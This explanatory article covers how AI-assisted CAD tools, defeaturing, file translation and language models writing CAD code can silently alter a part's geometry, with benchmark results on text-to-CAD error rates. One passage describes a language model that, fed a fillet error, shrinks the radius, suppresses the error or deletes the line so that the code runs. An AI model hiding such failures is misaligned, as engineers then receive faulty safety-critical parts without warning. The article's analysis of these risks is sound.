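# Hidden geometry errors in AI-assisted engineering design, and how safety-critical review catches them

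## What AI-assisted design tools do, and how a part is normally approved

AI-assisted engineering design uses optimisation software, machine-learning models and language models to produce, alter or assess the shape of a manufactured part. The shape is first defined in a computer-aided design (CAD) model, which engineers use to analyse the part and a workshop uses to make it. A geometry error is a difference between the intended shape and the shape in that model, such as a bolt hole that has closed or a wall that is a millimetre too thin. Engineers made such errors long before these tools existed, and the usual process from written requirement to finished part includes several checks for them.

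How thorough those checks must be depends on the part. A desk lamp with the wrong corner radius can be replaced, but when a part's failure could hurt people, an engineer has to accept or reject the model knowing that strangers will rely on the decision.

### The example bar and its CAD model

The worked examples use a simple part called the example bar, a flat aluminium bar 10 mm thick and 200 mm long. It is 60 mm wide for the first 100 mm and 40 mm wide for the rest, so each side steps inward by 10 mm at the middle. Each of the two inner corners at the step has a 4 mm radius fillet, which is a rounded transition in place of a sharp corner. The bar carries a pull of 32 kN along its length, roughly the weight of 3.3 tonnes.

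Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. The narrow half has a cross-section of 40 × 10 = 400 mm², so the average stress there is 32,000 / 400 = 80 newtons per square millimetre, or 80 megapascals (MPa). The average in the wide half is 53 MPa. The stress rises above these averages near the step, and the fillets are there to limit the rise.

*Learning-based 3D CAD model generation in mechanical engineering* (Baumeister, Bönsch et al., 2026), a survey of 78 publications, describes the boundary representation (B-rep) as the most widely used way to store solids in modern CAD systems. A B-rep defines a solid by its outer surface, which is made up of exact faces bounded by edges that meet at vertices. The example bar has 12 faces, 30 edges and 20 vertices, and each fillet is a quarter of a cylinder with a radius of exactly 4 mm. A mesh approximates the same surface with flat triangles,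 so each fillet becomes a row of narrow flat strips, and anyone who needs its radius has to estimate it from the triangles' corners.

Most industrial CAD programs also keep a parametric history, the ordered list of operations that built the solid. For the bar, the list might be to draw the stepped outline, extrude it by 10 mm, and round two edges with 4 mm fillets. If the designer changes the 40 mm width to 45 mm, the program reruns the list and updates the rest of the shape. A STEP file, the neutral format for passing B-rep models between CAD programs, normally omits this list, so the recipient gets two curved faces but no record that they were specified as 4 mm fillets.

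### From requirement to finished part

Practice differs between industries, but the *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* covers the whole sequence in unusual detail. Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (GSFC), wrote it for colleagues who design spacecraft structures with generative software.

The work starts with a written list of requirements, covering where the part meets its neighbours, the loads, the permitted deflection, the lowest acceptable natural frequency, thermal needs and candidate materials. McClelland asks designers to note where each requirement came from. For the example bar, the list would give the dimensions, the alloy, the 32 kN and the document or person that figure came from. A designer then builds the CAD model.

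Next comes the stress analysis. Finite element analysis (FEA) divides the part into many small elements and solves for their deformation under load, from which the stresses follow. (Engineers call this network of elements a mesh as well, though here it fills the inside of the part.) The analyst shrinks the elements until the result of interest stops moving by more than some threshold, for instance 5%, and then turns the stress into a margin of safety:

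margin of safety = allowable stress / (safety factor × calculated stress) − 1

A part with a negative margin fails the check. For metal parts, McClelland gives factors of generally 1.25 against yield (the onset of permanent stretching) and 1.4 against breaking. With an illustrative allowable stress of 240 MPa and the average stress of 80 MPa, the bar's yield margin is 240 / (1.25 × 80) − 1 = 1.4, well above zero. But the check must use the higher stress at the step, which depends on the fillets.

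The drawing states the tolerances, the amounts by which the finished part may differ from its stated dimensions. McClelland says modern computer-controlled machines generally achieve ±0.005 inch (0.13 mm), and recommends a looser 0.020 inch (0.5 mm) for free-form surfaces that touch nothing else. At Goddard, drawing and formal release usually take place in the project's own CAD program, so a generated model is often transferred from one program to another before release. Release is the approval step, when the people responsible sign, and from then on the released model and drawing define the part.

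After a workshop makes the part, an inspector measures it. For free-form parts, McClelland asks for at least a check on the location and size of each structural member, and he writes that inspection mainly looks for gross errors, such as machining from the wrong CAD model. A full 3D scan can compare the entire surface with the model. But all of these checks compare the part with the model, so if the model and its drawing lost a fillet before release, a part without that fillet passes. Somebody has to compare the model with the requirement before anyone signs off on it.

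### Five kinds of tool

AI now enters this sequence at almost every stage, through tools that have little in common technically.

Generative design comes in right after the requirements. The current example is Autodesk's Fusion 360, the main program in McClelland's guide. The engineer specifies regions the software must keep ("Preserves", such as the material around a bolt) and regions it must leave empty ("Obstacles", such as the space for the bolt and the tool that tightens it). The engineer also supplies the loads and supports, a material, a manufacturing method and a goal, such as maximum stiffness for a given mass. The software divides the available space into small cubes, repeatedly calculates which of them should hold material, and then fits a smooth surface to the result. It returns a solid that the engineer can edit and export as a STEP file. NASA calls this AI, although its core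 is optimisation rather than learning from examples.

Instead of the example bar, a generative tool would return another shape that carries 32 kN between the same two ends. The engineer could compare it with an intended shape only at the Preserves and Obstacles, and would have to check the rest for stress, stiffness and clearance. The cubes are too coarse to capture local stress peaks near the bolts, so McClelland requires a separate, detailed FEA before fabrication. In NASA's *Generative Design*, he reports weight savings of up to two-thirds and stress factors almost ten times lower than in parts designed by an expert human. These are a developer's figures for his own parts, and they come from analysing the shapes as delivered. He also says the algorithms "do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin.

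Text-to-CAD tools turn a written description into a CAD model. Usually, a language model writes code for a framework such as CadQuery, an open-source Python library, and running the code builds the solid. A script for the example bar needs only a few lines, one of which has to select the correct two edges and round them. Other systems generate a sequence of CAD commands directly. Baumeister and colleagues note in their survey that most of these use a vocabulary of lines, arcs, circles and extrusions that goes back to DeepCAD, a research system from 2021. This vocabulary has no fillet command, so a rounded corner can enter only as an arc in a sketch. They also call the creation of models that satisfy specific design requirements "a major open problem". Commercial vendors are still moving in this direction. Albright (2025) reported in *Engineering Technology Outlook 2026* that Autodesk had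 announced a future version of Fusion that would create CAD files from natural-language prompts.

AI assistants in commercial CAD programs work on the file the designer has open. They take in the current model and the designer's actions or typed request, and return a suggestion, a drawing view or a completed operation. In *Will AI Reduce the Need for Highly Specialized CAD Skills?*, written for Autodesk about its Fusion program, McGarry (2026) says that AI relieves the chores of constraining sketches, rebuilding geometry, managing drawings and searching for commands. A reviewer should treat these tasks differently because rebuilding geometry may change the solid, while searching for a command does not.

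Automatic defeaturing and repair tools simplify or clean up a finished CAD model. Defeaturing removes small features such as holes and fillets to make the model easier to analyse, and repair closes gaps or fixes faces damaged during import. McClelland recommends Fusion's Remove Features command, a defeaturing tool, for simplifying Obstacles, where removing detail speeds up the calculation and often improves the design. He does not describe the command as AI, and much software of this kind follows fixed geometric rules. However, *AI-Native CAD* (2026), a blog post by the software reseller Novedge, says AI features in CAD can now recognise imported holes and fillets and repair broken surfaces. A copy of the example bar without fillets would work well for estimating how far the bar stretches, but it would be the wrong model for finding the peak stress at the step and would be dangerous to release.

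Surrogate models are used at the analysis stage and do not change the shape. Trained on past simulations, a surrogate takes a shape and its operating conditions and predicts stress, drag or temperature without solving the equations, so a team can screen many candidates in the time one full simulation takes. *AI In CAD Statistics By Market Size And Tools (2026)* (2026), from the aggregator Sci-Tech Today, repeats a claim by the software company Neural Concept that the carmaker JLR went from 50 to 1,500 aerodynamic design evaluations a day. This is a vendor's figure reported second-hand, but it gives an idea of the scale on which companies use these models.

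### Loud errors, silent errors and safety-critical review

Many failures in this chain stop the work. McClelland's guide gives many examples: a STEP file does not import as a solid, the smooth surface fails to form around the optimised shape, or the FEA program cannot divide the part into elements and marks the spot with a red box. Engineers lose hours to these failures, and the error message is sometimes useless, but they notice the problem before anyone approves the part.

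A silent geometry change is a difference between the intended and the delivered shape that the software does not report. McClelland warns that generative design will likely close a bolt hole if the designer forgets to fill it with an Obstacle, and he mentions no error message. Removing both fillets from the example bar leaves it with 10 faces instead of 12, but it is still a closed, valid solid that opens, renders and accepts a finite element mesh. It loses only 69 mm³ out of about 100,000, and 0.2 g out of 270 g. A person will notice a strut that looks too thin, but is much less likely to notice a 4 mm radius that has become 3 mm, and may miss a fillet's absence on a screen full of parts.

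A review is safety-critical if the part's failure would be dangerous, whatever tool drew the part. The reviewer then needs positive evidence for each feature that the part's strength depends on, because a model can open and look right but still have wrong dimensions. Similarly, for spacecraft, McClelland considers his quick FEA procedure generally sufficient for prototypes and engineering units, while specialists verify flight parts more extensively. The evidence should also come from an independent check, with people, methods and inputs that do not share the original design's sources of error. Fusion makes this independence harder to achieve because it automatically carries the loads, supports and materials from the generative study into the stress analysis, which saves time but also carries over any mistakes in them. Each industry has its own rules on who must sign off on a part.

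### How widely engineers use these tools

Adoption figures for 2026 range from about a third to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. Albright surveyed 194 readers of the trade magazine *Digital Engineering* in late 2025 and found that 33% already used AI or machine learning and 12% used generative design, down from 16% a year earlier. Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, cites a January survey of 403 US engineers and engineering students in which 86.1% used AI tools of any kind in their work or studies.

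Software makers' figures also vary widely. *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the simulation software vendor SimScale, covers 350 senior engineering leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In February 2026, 80% of them reported pilot projects and 9% a mature programme. For design and CAD work, 79% reported assistants and 11% autonomous agents. Surrogate models were reported by 92%, but for 84% the use was limited. Autodesk's *The AI Imperative* reports that 40% of organisations across construction, media and manufacturing have AI in their design workflows.

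CIMdata (2026), a consultancy, surveyed industrial companies, software providers and service providers early in the year. It concluded in June that most of the market is still at an early stage and that providers have shipped far more AI than their customers have put to use. The 80% and 9% reported by SimScale, a vendor, fit this pattern, with trials almost everywhere and routine use in few places. None of these figures is a count of safety-critical parts whose shape came from an AI tool. The closest figure is from McClelland, who told DEVELOP3D, in *Text to spaceship*, that his group at NASA had found over 60 applications for its methods.

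Teams with AI-enabled workflows told SimScale that they evaluated an average of 56 design variants per programme, compared with 17 for conventional workflows. More variants mean more models that somebody has to check or discard. SimScale's press release, *Engineering AI Is Redefining Product Design* (2026), rounds the ratio of 3.3 up to "nearly four times", which is a reason to treat its other figures as approximate. According to the release, 87% of the organisations have the governance in place to let AI make pass/fail decisions at design gates, the points where a project needs approval to continue, and 8% routinely do so.

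## How design tools change a shape without saying so

A shape goes through several conversions before it becomes a released CAD model. Generative software divides the design space into cubes, then turns the cubes back into a smooth solid. An analyst removes small features, and a STEP file carries the result to another program, which repairs whatever it cannot read. The geometry tends to change unnoticed during these conversions because each step has its own test of success, and that test is rarely whether the result matches the intended shape.

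Software makers and practising engineers have documented that generative design, defeaturing and file translation can change a shape without alerting the user, but not how often this spoils a real part. The evidence that learned shape generators and language models that write CAD code do the same is mostly inference from how these methods work.

### Generative design: from cubes to a smooth solid

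The small cubes in a generative study, called voxels, also serve as finite elements for the stress calculation. McClelland, in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, calls the underlying technique topology optimisation and describes it as removing low-stressed elements through repeated stress analysis. After fitting the smooth surface, the software merges it with the Preserves and cuts it with the exact Obstacles. This last stage, known in Fusion as reconstruction, produces the B-rep solid that the engineer opens.

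The closed bolt holes that McClelland warns about occur because the software may put material in any space that no Obstacle occupies. A designer models the material around a bolt as a Preserve with a hole through it, but without an Obstacle in that hole, the software may fill it. The engineer may then see a neat boss in the right place, with solid metal where the bolt should go. The same omission can also produce a noticeable error, because material growing over an open tapped hole can make reconstruction fail.

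A bolt hole can keep its correct size and still be unusable if material blocks the path the bolt takes into it. For a quarter-inch bolt, McClelland specifies a clearance 0.608 inch (15.4 mm) across, which leaves room for the washer, the milling cutter and the position tolerance. The clearance must also be at least twice as long as the bolt so that someone can insert it.

Small features, by contrast, disappear because the software can use only a limited number of voxels. McClelland writes that these voxels often cannot represent features smaller than about 1% of the model's largest dimension. On the 200 mm example bar, that limit is 2 mm, so the 4 mm fillets are above it. On a part 600 mm long, the limit is 6 mm, so the 5.1 mm hole a machinist drills before tapping a quarter-inch thread may be lost.

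He suggests leaving such a hole out, loading the plain surface, and adding the hole after reconstruction. If a through hole causes trouble, he suggests making it blind for the run and opening it afterwards. Both workarounds are sensible, but they leave the model deliberately wrong until someone remembers to restore the hole.

The same shortage of voxels affects thin walls. McClelland asks for two or three voxels through the thickness of a small or thin feature, because the results are inaccurate with fewer. He told NASA that the algorithm sometimes leaves structures too thin. He did not give a cause, but too few voxels may be one.

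When a structure supports components of very different weights (McClelland's example is 10 kg and 0.5 kg), the Preserves for the lighter one sometimes end up disconnected from the rest of the structure. This is probably because material leading to a lightly loaded point carries little stress, so the optimiser removes it. The mounting pad stays where the designer put it in the model, but nothing supports it.

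A floating pad is easy to spot on a simple bracket but harder to spot on a dense one. The software may also show signs of the problem, such as a study status of "Completed" instead of "Converged", a solution with an error, or a run that stopped after fewer than about 20 iterations. To reconnect the pad, McClelland suggests adding load to it, joining it to a stronger Preserve by hand, or running a second study that starts from the main structure.

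Reconstruction can fail while appearing to succeed. Sometimes the software cannot build the editable smooth shape and instead returns what McClelland calls a fallback reconstruction, which he advises against using. When this happens, Fusion's design history lacks the rounded blue cube icon that represents the organic shape. A STEP file normally carries no design history, so a colleague who receives the part in that format usually can't see that the icon is missing.

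One of his remedies is to reconstruct the shape from one to five iterations before the last, which he expects to differ little from the final one. It is still a different shape, so any stress figures from the final iteration do not apply to it.

Even a successful reconstruction alters details:

- Traces of the voxels can leave members lumpy. Fusion's Cylindrify command turns a nearly round member into a true cylinder, which changes its cross-section.
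- During optimisation, an Obstacle is only a region without voxels. The exact Obstacle cuts the smooth shape afterwards, so it could shave a neighbouring member that the optimiser had counted as whole. McClelland documents the cut and the stray surfaces it leaves, while the thinning is an inference.
- An Obstacle with sharp edges leaves sharp inner corners in the part. McClelland tells designers to round the Obstacle wherever material will grow against it, and for 3D-printed parts he gives radii of 0.8 or 1.6 mm to avoid stress concentrations.
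- The organic shape can grow over a flat Preserve surface, which then vanishes in the merge. If a load was attached to that surface, the later stress analysis may fail to run, sometimes with no useful message. A surface without a load, such as a seat for a heater, would presumably disappear without causing any failure.

McClelland doesn't say how often any of these problems occur, and he was describing Fusion 360 as it was around 2022, so some details may have changed. He also argues that generative design reduces risk, because engineers can encode standards such as bolt edge distance in the study and because fewer handovers between designer and analyst mean fewer mistakes. That is plausible for requirements somebody has encoded, but if an Obstacle is missing from the study, none of the designs it generates will have that protection.

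His group built four versions of a telescope bracket, and their tests show that the analysis described the delivered shapes reasonably well and erred on the safe side for strength. In the three versions they vibrated, the lowest natural frequency came within 3% of the prediction, and the brackets they loaded to failure were generally much stronger than predicted. The tests were not designed to reveal missing features, though they could reveal one whose absence kept a bracket from fitting the test rig or carrying the load.

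### Defeaturing, and the simplified model that becomes the master

Analysts deliberately remove small holes and fillets from a model, a step called defeaturing, because these features force the mesh into tiny or badly shaped elements. Even one small feature can increase the computation by up to a factor of ten, according to *Analysis-Aware Defeaturing of Dirichlet Features* (2025). The simplified model solves quickly, but the analyst often has no estimate of how much the removal changed the answer. Buffa, Chanon and Vázquez (2020) wrote in *Analysis-aware defeaturing* that there were very few ways to quantify this effect. They derived an error estimate for removing one feature when solving a simple equation of the kind that describes steady heat flow.

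Both works belong to a line of research that tries to calculate this error after the fact. According to this research, the error concentrates around the boundary where the feature used to be. This is a problem for a fillet because the stress peaks in the same place, and the analyst may be looking for that peak.

Even conventional automatic tools can produce a simplified model that differs greatly from the original. Furness, Fletcher and Longstaff (2024), in *CAD geometry preparation issues effecting FE simulation accuracy*, used a common CAD program to simplify a machine-tool structure about 3.4 m across. One mode reduced the assembly to its silhouette. The other could remove the rounded corners of a square hole only by removing the whole hole, and when run automatically it left in several holes that should have been removed.

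They then compared the full and simplified models and found that every natural frequency had shifted, by a few hertz to over a hundred. Heat also flowed more easily through the simplified column, because the software had filled an air gap. They call this an extreme case, and no machine learning was involved. The example is useful because the simplified model ran without reporting an error, yet gave frequencies and temperatures for a structure that differed from the intended design.

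Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has used machine learning to help choose what to remove. In *CAD Defeaturing Using Machine Learning*, Owen, Shead and Martin (2019) started with 94 parts from the file-sharing site GrabCAD. Their software tried nine kinds of geometric operation on small faces, edges and sharp corners, meshed each changed part and measured the mesh elements nearby. They used the results to train models to predict mesh quality after each operation.

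For a new part, the tool lists the places likely to give poor elements and, for each place, the operations likely to help most. An analyst can preview the operations and choose, or use an automatic "greedy" mode that keeps applying the best-ranked operation to the worst place until every prediction passes a threshold.

The 2019 models learned from measures of how regular the elements are, how large they are, and how closely the mesh follows the geometry. None of these measures includes a load or a stress, and Owen and colleagues acknowledged that an analyst would consider such things. They also warned that fully automatic meshing risks removing geometry that the simulation needs unless the user checks it carefully.

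The tool could remove the fillets from the example bar, though nobody has reported running the bar through it. Each fillet is a face 6.3 mm by 10 mm, which counts as small if the analyst has asked for 10 mm elements. One of the nine operations removes a face and extends its neighbours until they meet. Applied to a fillet, it would leave a sharp inner corner between two flat faces. Well-shaped elements fit that corner easily, so the predicted mesh quality could rise even though the bar has lost the feature that limits the stress.

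The greedy mode can even worsen the mesh it is meant to improve. In the published demonstration, seven automatic operations cut the number of undersized elements from more than 10,000 to one. But two of them, which each removed a small edge, made the nearby mesh slightly worse, although the models had predicted an improvement.

The method is now in Cubit, Sandia National Laboratories' meshing program. According to Sandia's manual page *Machine Learning with the Geometry Power Tool*, the user selects a suggested change to preview it and double-clicks to carry it out, so a person still sees each step. In *A Survey of AI Methods for Geometry Preparation and Mesh Generation*, Owen, Brown and colleagues (2025) look ahead to reinforcement learning that would carry out the whole sequence of operations. That would give the analyst fewer chances to object.

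A model can be trained on the physics. The survey describes a 2024 study in which Shinde and colleagues labelled each operation on sheet-metal parts by its effect on the simulated result. Such labels require many computationally intensive simulations and hold only for one kind of physics. Sandia's own researchers still use mesh quality as a stand-in for the physics. *Supervised Learning for Computer-Aided Design (CAD)*, a 2025 research note by Parry, Winovich and colleagues, lists physics-based defeaturing as future work.

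A simplified model is harmless unless somebody mistakes it for the design. Users of COMSOL's simulation program can export the simplified object to STEP and other CAD formats, according to a part of its manual titled *Removing Small Geometric Entities with the Defeaturing Tools*. The exported file opens as an ordinary solid, and nothing in its shape shows that it was simplified for analysis.

We infer the remaining steps, in which a colleague picks up the cleaner file, adds a mounting hole and sends it for release. To lower that risk, an engineer can keep both versions together. Furness and colleagues did this for whole parts by storing the full and reduced assemblies as two configurations of one file, so users can switch between them and see what the reduction suppressed.

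### Translation and repair

CAD programs differ in their tolerance, the distance below which they treat two points as the same and a gap as closed. A STEP file also carries its own uncertainty value. Open CASCADE, which develops the free geometry library that CadQuery runs on, says its STEP reader takes the length units and this value from the file and uses both in the translation.

A tolerance mismatch is obvious when the receiving program is stricter than the file. *Solids Data Exchange*, an undated trade article in MoldMaking Technology, describes a file accurate to 0.001 mm imported into a system with a tolerance of 0.000001 mm. The receiving program finds gaps between neighbouring faces and cannot produce a solid. The engineer will probably then run a repair command, which is where unreported changes to the shape begin.

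The manual Open CASCADE's *Shape Healing* explains what repair does. An analysis function inspects the shape and leaves it alone, whereas a fixing function may modify, remove or construct parts of it. When more than one remedy is available for a fault such as a gap, the software can:

- raise the tolerance of an edge or corner, so that the gap remains but now counts as closed;
- add, remove or replace an edge;
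- move a corner or recompute a curve, which alters the geometry itself.

All three can produce a valid solid that looks the same on screen. Raising the tolerance doesn't move any geometry, but the gap may reappear when the model is opened in a program with a tighter tolerance.

One option in the library goes further. On a flat face, the outline of a hole is a closed loop of edges, and this option removes any loop that encloses a very small area. Open CASCADE leaves it off by default in its face-repair tool. In August 2015, however, its developers made a change titled "Remove small wires on face read from STEP", where "wires" means such loops. The tolerance determines which loops count as small. The default working precision of 0.0000001 is far below anything a workshop could make, so at that setting the option would remove little except debris from numerical errors.

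The risk grows when someone loosens the tolerance to import a difficult file. COMSOL's default import tolerance is 0.01 mm. COMSOL advises users to search for small faces up to 0.1 mm first, delete some or all of them, and then search again at, for instance, 0.5 mm. Most of the faces found at 0.1 mm will be slivers left over from modelling, but a search at 0.5 mm could also find a deliberate 0.4 mm radius at the bottom of a groove.

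The word "repair" can mislead. COMSOL's *Repairing and Defeaturing* describes a Repair operation that both mends defects and removes small details, and its tutorial describes it as quickly removing every feature it can within the tolerance. An engineer who expects Repair only to fix a broken file could easily miss that it also removes details from the shape.

The tools in the Open CASCADE library set status flags that distinguish "nothing needed doing", "done" and "failed", and they can supply a history of the modified pieces. The engineer sees this information only if the application's developer wrote code to request and display it.

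Geometry can also change where there is no gap. Machine Design, a trade magazine, warned that a translated surface can look the same as the original without being identical to it. In its example, converting between NURBS and B-splines, two ways of describing a curved surface, gives only a close approximation. Unlike a NURBS, an ordinary B-spline cannot represent a circular arc exactly. After conversion to a B-spline, a fillet on the example bar would be a free-form surface with a radius very close to 4 mm, and software that looks for cylinders might no longer recognise it as a fillet.

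McClelland's advice shows how conversions accumulate. When the CAD program Creo fails to import a Fusion part as a solid, he sends the part through a third program, Autodesk Inventor, and a different file format. He then sets a model accuracy by hand, runs a model check and fixes the errors. This is a reasonable way to recover a file, but the released geometry has been through several more steps since the designer last looked at it.

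### Learned shape generators

A learned shape generator is a neural network trained on a collection of shapes to produce new ones. A survey by Owen and colleagues lists several forms of output, including implicit functions, parametric splines and diffusion models (which start from random noise and refine it in steps). The arithmetic below is exact for the example bar, but its connection to a faulty part in a review is an inference.

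A common measure of error in training is the average distance between the generated surface and the intended one. Suppose a program scatters points evenly over the intended bar and measures the distance from each to the nearest point on the generated bar. The two fillets cover 126 mm² of a total surface of about 25,200 mm², so about one point in 200 falls on them. If the generator leaves both fillets out, those points are off by 0.4 mm on average, but the mean error over the whole bar is only about 0.002 mm.

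Another generated bar might have two perfect fillets but every surface 0.01 mm too far out, which is very good accuracy for a machined part. Its mean error would be 0.01 mm, more than four times that of the bar with no fillets, so training on this measure alone would favour the bar with sharp corners.

Averaging also favours typical forms. If half the bars in a training set have 2 mm fillets, half have 6 mm fillets, and the request gives no radius, a guess of 4 mm has the lowest average squared error. Its error is 4 mm², compared with 8 mm² for a guess of either 2 mm or 6 mm. The generator would therefore produce a radius that none of its examples had.

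Holes can vanish in the same way. Suppose every training part has one hole, equally likely to be at any of five places, and the network estimates how likely each point is to be solid. Each of the five places is solid in 80% of the parts, so if the software fills every point that is more likely solid than empty, the output has no hole, even though every example had one. This applies to generators that return a single best guess. A diffusion model instead draws one possibility at random, so it could produce a proper hole, though perhaps in the wrong place.

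Many networks store a shape as a signed distance function, which causes another problem at sharp edges. The function gives the distance from any point in space to the surface, with a minus sign inside the solid, so the surface is wherever the value is zero. The function is smooth close to a flat face, but it has a crease running out from every sharp edge. A network built from smooth functions can only approximate that crease, so the edge comes out slightly rounded.

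Turning the function back into a surface can add to this. A standard method samples the function on a grid, finds where its value crosses zero along the grid lines, and joins the crossings with flat facets. If a square corner falls in the middle of a grid cell, the facet cuts across it, removing a depth of about 0.35 times the cell width. With 100 cells along the 200 mm bar, each cell is 2 mm wide and the loss is 0.7 mm.

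At an inner corner, the same effect adds material, giving the model a small bevel that nobody specified. If the drawing still calls for a sharp corner, a stress analysis of the model may underestimate the stress in the part as drawn. A finer grid reduces the error. A generator that outputs exact faces and edges needs no grid, but it is still biased towards typical shapes.

### Language models that write CAD code

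Some losses in text-to-CAD are documented limits of the method. For example, most systems that generate CAD commands directly have no fillet command. A language model that writes ordinary CAD code has the command, but how it might still go wrong is inferred from how such code behaves. These errors are easy to reproduce by hand, regardless of the rates that benchmarks report.

The simplest hidden change occurs when the model fills in a value that the user didn't specify. If a user asks for "a stepped bar with fillets at the step", the model has to choose the fillet radius. The result looks like what the user asked for whether the radius is 2 mm or 5 mm. Misapplied conventions can cause larger errors. Suppose the user wants a bar 10 mm thick, but the code extrudes the outline by 10 mm in both directions from the sketch. The bar comes out 20 mm thick, and its average stress is half what it should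 be.

Code can also select the wrong edges to round. Before rounding, eight edges of the example bar run through its thickness, and only the two inner ones at the step should get a fillet. Code that rounds "all edges parallel to the thickness" runs without an error and produces a bar with 18 faces instead of 12. The six unwanted fillets are easier to overlook because the two required ones are present.

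A failed fillet is more serious, because the usual fix hides the failure. Suppose a designer asks to widen the narrow half of the bar from 40 mm to 54 mm. The step on each side shrinks from 10 mm to 3 mm, so a 4 mm fillet no longer fits on it. The geometry library will normally return an error.

In an ordinary CAD program, a person would see the failed feature in the history list. Many text-to-CAD systems instead send the error back to the language model and ask for corrected code. The model can reduce the radius, wrap the command so that the script continues if it fails, or delete the line. Each change produces code that runs and a valid solid, so a system that tests only for those will count it as a success. The designer then receives the shape with no error message. A safer system would stop and tell the designer that the two requirements conflict.

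Edits can also change features that the user never mentioned. Suppose the script places a bolt hole 60 mm to the left of the centre of area of the bar's large flat face. On the original bar, that centre is 90 mm from the wide end, so the hole is 30 mm from that end. Widening the narrow half from 40 mm to 45 mm moves the centre to 92.9 mm, which leaves the hole 2.9 mm out of place even though the edit was to the other end of the part. The hole would have stayed put if the script had measured from the midpoint of the bar's length.

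A script that refers to edges by number can put a fillet on the wrong corner after someone adds a feature, because the new feature can renumber the edges. CAD users had this problem with hand-built models long before language models wrote code. But they had built those models themselves and had some idea which features depended on which, whereas someone who types a request to a language model may never read the script. The script is still the best record of what happened, because a reviewer who compares two versions line by line can see that a fillet command was deleted.

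## How often language models get a part wrong

The error rate of text-to-CAD depends heavily on the part and on what the tester counts as an error. *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, produced a valid solid for 98.5% of 1,000 part descriptions. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gave the same model 50 engineering briefs at each of two settings and checked the results for strength, stiffness and weight. None of the 100 first attempts met every requirement in its brief.

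Both figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. A benchmark can test whether the model's code runs, whether the resulting solid is valid, whether its shape and dimensions match the request, or whether the part would do its job. Failures become harder to notice in roughly that order.

### Code that does not run

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) assembled 600 fully dimensioned parts for *Text2CAD-Bench* and asked seven general-purpose language models to write CadQuery scripts for them. They counted an attempt as invalid if the code crashed, ran for more than 60 seconds or produced empty geometry. Each model could retry up to three times after seeing the error message.

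Both models produced invalid output much more often as the shapes got harder. When the prompts described the finished shape, GPT-5.2 failed on 11% of simple shapes, 20% of parts that combined several cuts and standard features, and 68% of parts with free-form surfaces or profiles swept along a path. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 20%, 44% and 70% of the time on the same three groups, respectively. When the prompts listed construction steps instead, both models failed slightly more often at every level of difficulty.

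Gemini 3 Flash seems to be an exception to this pattern, with 13% invalid at the hardest level, but this needs confirmation because its published results appear to contain a copying error. Its rates for the two harder levels are identical, and two of its shape scores exactly match those of another model, GLM 4.7.

Models also often produce invalid designs when the parts have to fit together. *MUSE* (Dong, Li and Wu, 2026) tested 15 models on 106 designs such as chairs, tables and card holders, most with several components. GPT-5.5 wrote code that ran for 82 of the designs, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 81. On average, the nine closed-source models wrote code that ran for 43% of the designs, and the six open-source models for 22%.

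The newest models do far better on simple parts. *CAD-WAM* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, on 7,962 parts from DeepCAD. GPT-6 Astra failed to produce a usable solid for two parts (0.025%), and Claude Opus 5.5 failed for 722 (9.1%).

This was a much easier test than MUSE. Every part consists of extruded sketches, and the descriptions give the dimensions and the order of construction. After each operation, the model also received three views of the solid so far and its measured overall size. The near-perfect score is due to the simple task as well as the better model.

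The scoring was lenient too. If an operation failed, the software stopped and exported whatever the model had built by then, and the attempt counted as invalid only if there was nothing usable to export. For example, if a model extruded a mounting plate correctly but then failed to cut the bolt holes, the plate without holes would count as valid.

### Valid solids

Dong and colleagues ran four geometric checks on each exported file. The first three find open surfaces, faces joined in physically impossible ways, and faces that cut through each other. The fourth finds separate components that overlap, such as a chair leg that runs into the seat.

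Claude Opus 4.7 produced 81 designs whose code ran, and 62 of them passed all four checks. GPT-5.5 produced 82, of which 73 passed. Overlapping components caused most of Opus 4.7's failures on these checks. An overlap is easy to miss in a rendered image because it lies inside the material, but the components cannot be assembled as drawn.

The other three checks caught very little. Among the closed-source models, 43% of all scripts ran, and at least 41% of all scripts passed each check. Someone reviewing a single part therefore learns little from finding that the solid is closed and valid, since nearly all of the scripts that ran produced such a solid.

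### Shape scores and the missing hole

To measure whether a solid has the right shape, researchers usually compare it with a reference model. One common score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = volume shared by both solids / volume covered by at least one of them

Identical solids score 1 and solids that do not touch score 0. The other common score, Chamfer distance, averages the distance from points scattered over each surface to the nearest point on the other. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the calculation is:

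Chamfer distance = 1,000 × (average squared distance from generated to intended surface + average squared distance from intended to generated surface)

They first scale each part so that its longest side is about 1. A lower score is better. Other researchers scale the parts differently, scatter more points or don't square the distances, so Chamfer distances from different papers are rarely comparable.

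Both scores can be excellent even when a hole is missing. Suppose the example bar should have a 6 mm bolt hole through its wide half and a language model leaves it out. The hole's volume is only 283 mm³, and the bar's is about 100,000 mm³, so the IoU is 0.997. A bar that has the hole but is 11 mm thick instead of 10 mm scores only 0.91, even though it could carry more load.

The Chamfer distance is even less sensitive. The wall of the hole makes up under 1% of the surface, and no point on it is more than 5 mm from one of the bar's flat faces. Leaving out the hole adds about 0.0016 to the score. That is too little to detect, because scattering 8,192 points twice over the same perfect bar gives a score of about 0.05 just from the points landing in different places.

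Li and colleagues centre both solids and scale them to fit a box of the same size before comparing them, so the score doesn't reflect errors in position or overall size. A bar drawn in inches instead of millimetres would get a perfect score despite being 25.4 times too long, wide and thick.

Other measures do detect the missing hole. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the two surfaces, here 5 mm, and Li and colleagues report it alongside the averages. They also compare the Euler characteristic, a number computed from the mesh that is 2 for a solid block and falls by 2 with each separate through hole. This detects a missing through hole, but not a missing fillet or a hole that is too small or in the wrong place.

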